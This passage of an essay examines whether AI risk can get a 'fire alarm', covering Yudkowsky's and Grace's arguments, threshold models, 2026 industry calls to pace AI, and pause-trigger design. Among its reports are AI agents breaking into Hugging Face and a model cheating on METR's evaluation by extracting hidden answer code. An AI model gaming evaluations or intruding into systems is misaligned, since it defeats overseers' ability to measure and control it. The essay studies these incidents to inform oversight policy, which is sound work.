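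### Scoring the 2017 essay

Yudkowsky's prediction that timelines would stay unclear has held so far. The day before the Riemann proof, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* (2026) that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, or might not. This is close to how Yudkowsky had said a good forecaster would sound, whether the big development was a day or decades away. He also made the bolder claim that timelines would stay unclear until shortly before AGI arrives. Nobody can check that without knowing when AGI will arrive, since disagreement in 2026 would be unremarkable if AGI came in 2050.

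Yudkowsky also predicted that prestigious heads of major research groups would still be writing articles against worrying about human extinction when all but the last piece of AGI was in place. This looks wrong for the leading companies in 2026, whose heads are among the people giving the warnings. Some of their staff go further. Yudkowsky could reply that LeCun is prestigious and still dismissive, but if one holdout is enough to make the prediction true, its truth would be little evidence of whether the field as a whole could recognise danger. He also expected that it would become acceptable to call AGI ten years away only once the signs were blatant, very soon before the end. Researchers now say two or three years in public and keep their reputations, so either the end is close or he overestimated how long people would be embarrassed to predict that AGI was near.

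He predicted that if the public panicked, it would be by coincidence and from terrible reasoning, perhaps after a Hollywood film, and over relatively trivial dangers. There has been worry but no general panic, so strictly speaking the prediction remains open. People do worry about serious dangers, though. In an AP-NORC poll covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of Americans called AI development too fast. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a threat to human survival, although people worried more about others using AI to do harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted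 to slow development without stopping it.

A Minnesota truck driver who spoke about the AP-NORC findings mentioned the film "Terminator", but his main fear was that self-driving lorries would take his job. People's sense of the danger also seems to depend partly on politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI might end humanity. In 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups lived through the same events, but only liberals became more worried, which one would not expect if everyone had interpreted those events the same way.

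Another passage in the essay has aged badly. Yudkowsky wrote that one of the things that would finally convince leading scientists was an AI that seemed pretty smart in conversation, and that such a system would already be an AGI. ChatGPT and its successors seem smart in conversation to many people, but hardly anyone concluded in 2022 that AGI had arrived. He also assigned significant probability to a secret project that would show the outside world little before the end. OpenAI and Anthropic have withheld some things for weeks or months, but they also sell their models to the public and advertise what the models can do.

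Yudkowsky's central prediction, that no alarm would sound before an AGI was running, had held as of December 2026. He made an exception for AGI itself because he assumed that people would recognise it. In November, Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived, and LeCun answered with a list of things that a teenager can do and a machine can't. NDTV notes that researchers have no agreed threshold for AGI or for superintelligence. If machines reach human level in mathematics years before they reach it in driving or housework, people may still be arguing about whether AGI exists after it does, and Yudkowsky's assumption would be wrong.

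## Whether people can act together without an alarm

Yudkowsky's forecast that no alarm would sound had held by the end of 2026, but it matters only if people need an alarm. Katja Grace doubts that they do. In her 2021 essay, she argues that almost no danger, fire included, gets such an alarm, and that people respond anyway, though more slowly and awkwardly. She takes no view on whether AGI will ever get one.

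### How concern builds up

Suppose a few people in a room notice a faint burning smell. In Grace's account, one of them asks, sounding merely curious, whether anyone else smells it. Another sniffs and agrees, a little less casually, and a third gets up to look. Each person shows some concern, watches how the others react, and then goes further or drops the subject.

Grace gives two examples from her own life. One night she smelled smoke, checked the house and found people on Twitter who smelled it too, so the fire was probably large and far away. Her boyfriend then woke up and came to ask her about it, which would be odd if being around others mainly made people too ashamed to speak. Another time, she was standing in a foreign square with colleagues when they heard an enormous bang. They joked about bombs, responded to the jokes with more jokes, and all moved on except Grace, who quietly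 searched for news on her phone. She thinks the same process was at work both times, but that in the square it lowered people's concern.

Grace accepts that a group can talk itself out of a reasonable fear, and she admits that the process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI. She still expects concern to rise, but more slowly than it should.

Grace therefore gives different advice. People who thought it too early to act on AI learn nothing about the danger from hearing that no alarm will come, so she doesn't think they should rush into action for that reason alone. She thinks they should allow for the general bias towards calm and keep weighing the evidence. She is right that the lack of an alarm isn't evidence of danger. But Yudkowsky's complaint about people with no schedule still applies, because anyone who keeps weighing the evidence must eventually decide how much is enough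 to act.

### Ozone, recombinant DNA and climate change

Grace lists several dangers that people worried about without any alarm that she knows of. She says she worked from memory and a quick look at Wikipedia, so her cases need checking.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Nobody had observed such a loss, and manufacturers disputed the theory. Even so, Johnson Wax dropped CFCs from its sprays the following year, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

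Grace names a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences as the nearest thing to an alarm, but she overlooks a better candidate, the Antarctic ozone hole. In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving CFC production. The hole probably helped by frightening the public, but international action was already well under way. Governments had signed a framework treaty two months before the British report came out, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the Montreal delegates set the hole aside because scientists had not yet explained it.

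Recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different species, is her best case. In 1971 the virologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg of Stanford to object to Berg's plan to put DNA from a tumour-causing monkey virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows they all did. At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, about 140 people replaced the moratorium with safety rules, over the objections of James Watson, who had signed the letter. Nobody had fallen ill, so this was a real pause without a disaster or even a near miss. But Berg's letter worked much like an alarm, because every biologist in the field learned from it what to stop doing and that their colleagues had read the same request.

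Climate change fits her argument less well. In 1979 a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and governments signed a climate treaty in 1992. Yearly emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Plenty of people became worried, as Grace says, but they didn't manage to act together on anything like the scale of the problem they feared.

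How much people had to give up seems to explain much of the difference. Chemical companies could develop substitutes for CFCs, and Berg's colleagues gave up a few experiments for some months, whereas whole economies run on fossil fuels. AI companies, with their investors and rivals, have much more to lose from a pause than Berg did. Three cases can't establish a rule, though. People remember these three partly because somebody spoke up, so a list like this is less likely to include dangers that nobody mentioned in time.

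### What it costs to have no alarm

One reader commented under Grace's essay that she had refuted something Yudkowsky never said, and that he could agree alarms are rare. The reader thinks that ways of creating common knowledge are hard to set up, so most dangers lack one and people coordinate badly as a result. The comment's examples are COVID-19, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Chernobyl meltdown and global warming.

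The reader is right that the rarity of alarms doesn't make their absence harmless, but some of the examples support this better than others. Engineers argued against launching Challenger the night before, and their managers overruled them, so an alarm would have told the managers little. Neither a list of only failures nor Grace's list can show how often people succeed or fail without an alarm. But the biologists of 1974 did coordinate before anything went wrong.

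COVID-19 is the most telling of the four cases because concern built up gradually and the delay caused many deaths. In many places in March 2020, infections were doubling about every three days, and at that rate waiting two weeks multiplies them by about 25. Sen Pei and colleagues at Columbia University estimated that the same American restrictions one week earlier would have prevented roughly half of the deaths up to early May. The pandemic is an imperfect example of a missing alarm, since the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency in January, but it shows how dangerous a slow response can be when a threat grows exponentially.

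### Whether talk can keep up

The biologists took about three years to get from a telephone call to a moratorium. The ozone treaty came thirteen years after the first paper. If AI systems sped up AI research tenfold, AI would progress as much during three years of slowly rising concern as it now does in thirty years.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models have gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

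Grace could answer that the discussion can start before the explosion. People had argued about AI risk for years before 2026, and many may have been nearly ready to speak publicly. Once some do, others can follow within days. But passing laws, agreeing treaties and checking that people obey them take much longer. The objection about speed is therefore stronger against a plan to start discussing the danger late than against one that finishes the discussion early and leaves only the decision.

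### A hundred people in a square

Concern can seem stuck for years and then spread in a week. The sociologist Mark Granovetter offered an explanation in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) based on each person's threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted, and the person with threshold 1 then joins in. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

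If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter points out that a newspaper would describe a mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

Thresholds that follow a bell curve can produce a similar jump. If they average 25 with a standard deviation of 12, about four people out of 100 act. If the average stays the same but the standard deviation is 13, nearly everyone acts, because slightly more people are willing to go early and they set off the rest.

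Two groups with nearly the same private opinions can therefore behave in opposite ways, and a poll of those opinions won't show how a group will act. The model also supports Grace's argument, because nobody in the square needs common knowledge. Each person only has to see how many others have already joined.

In the earlier example, the two AI developers chose without seeing each other's decision. If one instead decides first and the other sees its choice, then at a 30% chance of danger the second does best to follow a pause, since a joint pause is worth 1.6 and continuing is worth 0. The first developer still needs to be about 71% sure that the other will follow, but it can lower this threshold by planning a short pause and resuming if the other doesn't join. If that reduces the loss from pausing alone from 4 to 0.4, it needs to be only 20% sure.

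Stopping first doesn't help in the other version of the example, where a developer gains 3 by continuing alone. If its rival stopped, the developer would carry on unless it thought the danger was much greater than 30%.

### The statements of 2026

Amodei had sounded worried well before September 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January he published a 38-page essay on the "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-level damage unless people acted quickly. In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month.

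On 8 September, Jacob Coxon posted his warning as he left Anthropic. He got ten friends to repost it, according to a column in the Cyprus Mail. *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, in The Week, reports that one of his posts drew more than 172 million views and that other insiders soon spoke up. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the risk that AI kills everyone at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

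Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

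Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as an employee. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what other companies did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

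Amodei said he hadn't wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the extra time would have been useless. The models of the day were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, and he compared the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He had been willing to warn the world of catastrophe in January, so fear of looking alarmist can't have been all that held him back, though Yudkowsky might suspect that an explanation that had nothing to do with embarrassment was a flattering excuse.

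Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, quickly agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Altman saying that pacing had been a major topic inside OpenAI for some weeks. If so, he was already close to his threshold, and Amodei's essay may have made it easier to say publicly what people at OpenAI were discussing in private. This would fit Grace's account of how concern spreads.

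### Common knowledge of what, and among whom?

No single event brought these people together. Amodei cited an incident and a trend, while Coxon spoke out early by resigning, at some personal sacrifice. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal. The heads of four leading developers had now called for slower progress or backed someone who did, and this could be common knowledge among them.

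Amodei and Musk meant different things by slower progress. Amodei wanted companies to keep training models but improve them more slowly. Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Under Musk's version, an intelligence explosion inside a company could continue unimpeded.

Outsiders also had reason to wonder whether the leaders were sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. National Review shared David Sacks's suspicion that the leading companies would benefit from regulation. These suspicions make Amodei's words a weaker signal of what he believed, but they don't show that he was wrong, since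 a leader can sincerely fear AI and still profit from a slowdown.

The response in Washington was mostly discouraging. President Trump called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax" and said whoever won at AI would win overall. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves and that hurried rules would lose "the race to China". Vice President JD Vance told the companies that if they were building Frankenstein, they should stop. House Democrats wanted to cancel a recess to pass AI laws, and John Kennedy, a Republican senator, proposed a bill requiring AI models to have a "kill switch".

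Vance's advice works if each company would gain by stopping regardless of what its rivals did. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom The Week also quotes, thinks the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, which governments exist to resolve. Trump and Johnson had a similar worry about China, but concluded that America must not slow down. Embarrassment doesn't seem to have stopped any of the three politicians from acting. An alarm would therefore have done little for them if it only made worrying respectable, though it might have done a lot if it persuaded them that the danger mattered more than winning the race.

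The Chinese state newspaper Global Times treated Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. So people in Beijing and San Francisco could read the same essay, know that the others had read it, and still disagree about whether it was a warning or a manoeuvre. An international slowdown would need much more than common knowledge among a few American executives.

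### What had changed by December

The promise of outside evaluators spread furthest. Anthropic had begun working with them by 30 November, when Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He notes there that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps. Trump and six technology companies had signed the accord in September, but it was voluntary, so signing it did not require Trump to reverse his earlier refusal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that the companies have let evaluators in but not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

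Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next leading model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, and that no particular incident prompted the delay. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had released two improved models as recently as 9 November.

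This resembles the short trial pause in the example of the two developers. It is public and limited, and Anthropic can end it if nobody follows. It also seems to have cost the company little in the stock market. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that its shares rose about 8% on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster, so it is little evidence of whether Anthropic would accept a pause that seriously harmed it.

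Anthropic's waiting periods give a better idea of how much depends on others joining. The company said that when a newly trained model advances its capabilities, it would try waiting 14 days before using that model to help build more powerful successors. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days at first, which is at least four times as long.

Amodei's critics thought even the law was too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop it first. By December, the escalation had moved industry leaders towards slower development, but Amodei, at least, still rejected a halt.

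Hours after Amodei's sequel, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company wants common standards because a laboratory that slows down alone can't tell whether the others are slowing down too.

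Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to one that did not. They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word, and OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures. But OpenAI calculates these figures with internal code that its rivals cannot inspect, whereas people in Granovetter's square can see who has joined.

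## Whether an agreed trigger can create common knowledge

Katja Grace points out that people build fire alarms. Someone decided how much smoke should set off the bell, and someone taught the people in the building to leave when it rings. She doubts that anyone would run outside so fast if alarms were natural objects that people had discovered, even if those objects detected fire equally well.

She thinks much the same about AI. Any new development worries some people and leaves others calm, so it is unlikely to create common knowledge by itself. A change in the social situation is more likely to do so, and so Stephen Hawking's warning about AI was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was. She thinks AI seems to have no alarm because nobody has built one, which leaves open whether anybody could.

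### How an alarm gets people to leave

Grace guesses that fire alarms mostly help people who haven't noticed the fire, such as those who are asleep. But she also considers how an alarm might prompt people to leave when they have smelled smoke and stayed seated.

An alarm gives people some evidence of fire that doesn't depend on their own judgment. When Grace gets up to look for a fire because she smells smoke, people often think she is being foolish, but she would seem reasonable if an alarm had gone off. She compares relying on an alarm to hiring McKinsey, since people who rely on an outside standard don't have to stake their own reputation on being right.

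A fire alarm may also work through authority. Students leave a hall of residence partly because the university will make trouble for them if they stay. The university wrote that policy long before any fire, so nobody could take it as a sign of panic. Grace suggests that people could use this by writing cautious policies while they are still far from the danger.

People may also leave because they said they would. Someone who dismisses the smoke but promises to leave if the bell rings can later do so without admitting fear. Grace doubts that this explains much about real fire alarms, but it seems to her to be one way people think about AI. People may also leave because it is the norm, something considerate people do when a bell rings.

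Authority, promises and norms can all get people to leave a building even when they are sure there is no fire, whereas evidence works only if it persuades them. This matters for a pause because it may have to include developers who think AGI is decades away.

Grace objects to any explanation based on common knowledge because alarms sometimes fail to get people to leave, so nobody who hears one can be certain that the others will think leaving is normal. This rules out common knowledge in the strict sense. But the weaker notion of common p-belief requires only that everyone be confident enough, and an alarm that usually works could provide that confidence.

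### Five evacuations of an underground station

*To Prevent 'Panic' In An Underground Emergency* (Proulx and Sime, 1991) tested the effect of a bell by itself. Working for the transport authority in Newcastle, Proulx and Sime evacuated the most complicated station on its underground network five times. The bell rang every time, but passengers received different information along with it.

| Evacuation | What passengers had besides the bell |
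|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | Two members of staff |
| 3 | Brief announcements that gave no directions |
| 4 | Two members of staff, and announcements telling people what to do |
| 5 | Improved announcements telling people what to do |

Proulx and Sime measured how long people took to start moving, how long the station took to clear, and whether people behaved appropriately. They report that passengers left quickly and safely in the fourth and fifth evacuations, and conclude that staff should promptly tell the public what is happening, what to do and why.

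Both successful evacuations included clear instructions. The bell was an impersonal standard, but people evidently needed more than a bell. The second evacuation, which had two members of staff but no instructions, was unsuccessful, while the fifth succeeded without staff.

The trials can't show whether people responded to the announcements out of obedience or belief. A station announcement has authority, and it also gives people evidence if it explains what has happened. The trials also didn't test prior commitment, because the passengers hadn't promised anything. There was only one evacuation of each kind, so some of the differences could also be due to who happened to be in the station that day.

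Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that a pause trigger would work if an institute announced only that AI systems had crossed a threshold, since that would be like ringing the bell alone.

Officials may also hesitate to sound the alarm. *Crowd facilities, management and communications in disasters*, a later paper that draws on the same trials, discusses a pattern of delayed public warnings in disasters such as the King's Cross underground fire and connects the delays with misconceptions about panic. An official with an alarming test result might likewise delay publishing it for fear of frightening investors, so an agreement should include a deadline for publishing results.

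### What people know when a trigger fires

People who hear that a trigger has fired might conclude any of four things:

- AI systems have crossed the threshold.
- Danger is near.
- A pause is due.
- The other parties will pause.

An agreed trigger can create common knowledge of some things without others. Suppose five AI companies publicly agree to stop training larger models for three months if a named institute announces that any model has passed a set threshold. The institute then makes the announcement. Every company knows the agreement, has heard the announcement and knows that the others have too. On David Lewis's account of common knowledge, they can all infer that a pause is due, and they all know that the others can infer it.

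The chief scientist at one of these companies may think the line is meaningless and AGI is thirty years off. He still knows that a pause is due, just as a driver at a red light on an empty road knows that she is supposed to stop. A pause is "due" when the companies owe it to one another under their agreement, even if some of them don't think it is wise.

A trigger can therefore make it common knowledge that AI has crossed the threshold and that a pause is due, even while people still argue about whether danger is near. Yudkowsky's forecast concerned that last question, so an agreed trigger could work even if he is right that every sign of AGI will stay open to dispute.

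But the companies also need to expect one another to pause. In the earlier example, when the chance of danger was 30%, each of the two developers had to be about 71% sure that the other would stop. A signed agreement may raise that confidence, though broken promises may lower it.

The dispute about danger can return here. If everyone knows that the chief scientist considers the pause pointless, they have reason to doubt that his company will keep to it. With an agreed trigger, he doesn't have to change his mind about AGI, but the other companies must then believe that something else will hold him to the agreement, such as a penalty or his company's reputation.

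### Agreeing on the conditional

As Karnofsky notes, people who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can still sign the same if-then commitment. His Carnegie Endowment paper suggests that those who expect the capability soon might sign because they expect important protections soon, and the rest because they expect to do little more than run some tests.

Suppose a pause would cost a company $10 billion. A director who thinks there is a 2% chance of ever reaching the threshold expects a promise to pause to cost $200 million, and might sign it to reassure regulators. A director who puts the chance at 60% expects it to cost $6 billion, but might sign too, if they think the protection is worth more.

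But an if-then commitment is easiest to agree on when the parties think they will never have to keep it. The sceptical director signed partly because she never expected to pay. If the trigger fires, she faces the full $10 billion cost. She will have learned that she was wrong about how soon the capability would arrive, but she may still doubt that it is dangerous.

Both directors must also accept that the capability would justify a pause if it came. That is fairly easy in Karnofsky's example of a model that can coach someone through making a weapon of mass destruction, since hardly anyone would want to release such a model without protections. It is harder if the capability is automating AI research. Some people expect that to cause an intelligence explosion and others expect diminishing returns to slow progress, so they disagree about whether the capability would justify a pause as well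 as when it will arrive.

Governments could use the same approach. According to Transformer, a publication about AI policy, a group of prominent academics has proposed a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a model showing some capability, to "candidate policy responses". This would save time in a crisis, but it would not automatically trigger a pause, because somebody would still have to choose a response.

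### What the parties need

For a trigger to get several developers to pause together, it needs at least five things:

1. a public rule that every party has accepted
2. a public reading, meaning a result that all the parties see and know the others have seen
3. an announcer whose word the parties have agreed to accept
4. a specified response, including what must stop, for how long and who decides when it can restart
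5. a general expectation that the others will comply

Specifying the response prevents the kind of confusion that arose in September 2026, when Dario Amodei and Elon Musk both favoured slower progress but meant different things by it. The response should be as definite as the directions given in the Newcastle station.

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (2024) shows how hard it can be to write the rule. Under this proposal, countries would agree to act once AI came too close to escaping control, and the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States, China and elsewhere would decide when that had happened. A commenter complained that the proposal was presented as a solution but left the crucial details to these institutes.

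That complaint is fair, but delegating the decision isn't necessarily a mistake. Courts rule every day on whether somebody acted "reasonably", and people mostly accept the ruling even when they dislike it, because they share a court whose decision counts. If the American institute announced that AI had come too close and the Chinese institute denied it, there would be no ruling for both countries to accept.

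### When the reading is in dispute

A numerical threshold seems to avoid this problem because anyone can tell whether a number exceeds it, but getting that number is difficult.

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

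How should one score a task that a model completes by cheating? METR tried three answers. Suppose developers had agreed to pause once any model reached a time horizon of 24 hours:

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Would a 24-hour trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
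| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. A developer that wanted to continue could cite METR's usual method, and a rival that wanted a pause could reply that a model able to steal the answer key is almost as worrying as one that does the work.

The parties could have settled this in advance by choosing a scoring method, but they might not have thought of cheating. Deciding who bears the burden of proof would be safer. If the trigger fires unless tests can rule out a time horizon of 24 hours, it fires however the cheating is scored, since even the first interval extends to 40 hours. Developers would then have a reason to pay for better tests, because an imprecise result would count against them. They would also have to pause more often when there was no danger.

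A judgment can also be less disputed than a number. Despite the spread of its estimates, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it would not fully automate AI research. METR based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other scores that OpenAI had supplied. A pause agreement that relied on METR's overall verdict would clearly not have been triggered.

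The other parties might not have trusted METR's evaluation, however, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and that the review did not change its conclusions. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, and warns readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An announcer for a pause trigger would need the right to publish its verdict without the developer's permission.

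Another problem is that a model's score can depend on the set-up used for the test. GPT-6 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and gives higher scores for solving them in fewer moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one set-up and 99.9% with another. A trigger at 90% would fire only with the second set-up.

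Both scores are correct, but they come from different set-ups. In the standard set-up, every company's model gets the same simple software and has to choose which notes to keep as it plays. In the other, features designed by OpenAI also let Astra keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense its record of the game when that record gets long. ARC Prize uses the standard set-up to compare models fairly and the other to see how well a model performs with its maker's tools. The choice of set-up can matter more than how much reasoning the model does. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features even when its reasoning was set to "none".

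OpenAI had already complained that the standard set-up made its models look worse than they were. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official software threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, and later its oldest moves. When OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

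OpenAI had a reason to argue for the more generous set-up because high scores are good publicity, but it would have the opposite incentive if a high score could force it to pause. Disputes that researchers now settle amicably could become much harder to resolve once billions of dollars depended on them.

For a trigger about danger, the parties should generally test each model with the set-up that gets the most out of it, since both a developer automating its research and someone who stole the model would use that set-up. A model could then cross the line months after its release because someone had found a better set-up. Karnofsky accepts a version of this problem, since he thinks testers will probably never be able to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous capability.

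The public may also learn the wrong number. After Astra's release, many reports compared its score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different set-ups. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up that produced Sol's 7.8%. TNW itself published the mismatched figures before explaining the problem. The misleading comparison could easily have become something close to common knowledge among readers.

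Yudkowsky's argument extends to triggers only if a ruling is as open to dispute as the evidence behind it. Both readings in these examples were open to dispute, but an agreement can make the ruling itself the trigger. In football, for example, a goal stands if the referee gives it, even if the replay shows everyone in the stadium that the referee was wrong. The players have common knowledge of the decision even if they disagree about whether the ball crossed the line. Developers could do the same if they agreed to follow an announcer's ruling even when it was wrong, but that is a lot to ask of a company that has to stop work because of the mistake.

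### Real thresholds and agreed ones

Even an undisputed line may have little effect if crossing it does no harm. Experiments on climate cooperation show how much the harm matters.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that fear of a catastrophic threshold can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. When people knew where the threshold was, they almost always stayed on the safe side of it. This held even when they were uncertain how bad the catastrophe would be, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay brought the prisoner's dilemma back.

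Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how much uncertainty about a threshold it takes to undermine cooperation. They put 500 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, every member lost €15.

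The students first proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution. Everyone saw these pledges and knew they weren't binding. In some groups the students knew the threshold was 150 chips. In others they knew only the range, and a computerised spinning wheel set the threshold afterwards.

| Threshold | Groups out of ten that made sure of avoiding catastrophe | Students who contributed at least what they had pledged |
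|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of escaping. Cooperation collapsed when the range widened from 10 chips to 20, as the theory had predicted. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range w chips wide, one more chip within that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1/w, which is worth 15/w euros to the buyer. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05, so it is worth buying only if 15/w is at least 0.95, which means w can be at most about 15.8.

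Agreeing on an exact number for a pause trigger would not be enough to put developers in the first row. The students in that row had an agreed number and also a reason to keep to it, because each of them lost €15 if they missed 150 by even a single chip.

Suppose instead that the true threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 200, and the group merely agrees to aim for 150. A student who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95 and raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which costs her €0.15 on average. She gains by falling short of the agreed number even though it is clear. The students in the last row were in a similar position. They had proposed targets and made pledges, but only 18% contributed what they had promised.

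An AI developer that reaches an agreed limit of 24 hours faces the same temptation, because continuing to 25 hours may not cause a disaster. If there is a point beyond which people can no longer control an AI system, nobody knows where it is. Barrett told Climate Central that scientists could never reduce their uncertainty about climate thresholds to near zero, and AI researchers have far less evidence to work with.

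An agreed line can still help developers who would each stop at some point if the others did, because it gives them a place to stop together. But if each would gain by continuing alone, somebody has to penalize crossing the line. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, whose trade restrictions helped to protect the ozone layer when fear of the damage alone might not have been enough.

Their formula also gives some reason for hope, because the range of uncertainty a group can tolerate grows in proportion to the loss. If catastrophe had cost each student €150, they could have tolerated a range of about 158 chips, wider than any in the experiment. People who think AI could kill everyone believe the potential loss is vastly greater than any profit from continuing. Developers who all believed this might cooperate despite great uncertainty about where the danger begins, though in the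 model doing nothing is also stable if everyone expects the others to do nothing. Developers who don't believe it would base their decision on a much smaller loss.

In the model, a group that is uncertain about the threshold stays safe by contributing enough to meet the highest value in the range. The equivalent for AI is to stop at the earliest point where danger might begin, which means accepting many false alarms.

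Even an uncertain threshold seems better than none. The more recent paper *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* notes that groups cooperate more when they know a threshold exists, but not exactly where, than when they face no threshold.

### False alarms

Suppose 2% of new AI models have some dangerous capability, and a test detects it in 90% of those models but also wrongly reports it in 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 18 dangerous ones and 98 harmless ones, so about 84% of its alarms would be false.

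An office can tolerate a fire alarm with a worse record than this because a false alarm means only ten minutes in the car park. A long pause needs a more reliable alarm. With the payoffs in the two-developer example, a joint pause was worthwhile only if the chance of danger exceeded one in six, and a flagged model here is slightly less likely than that to be dangerous.

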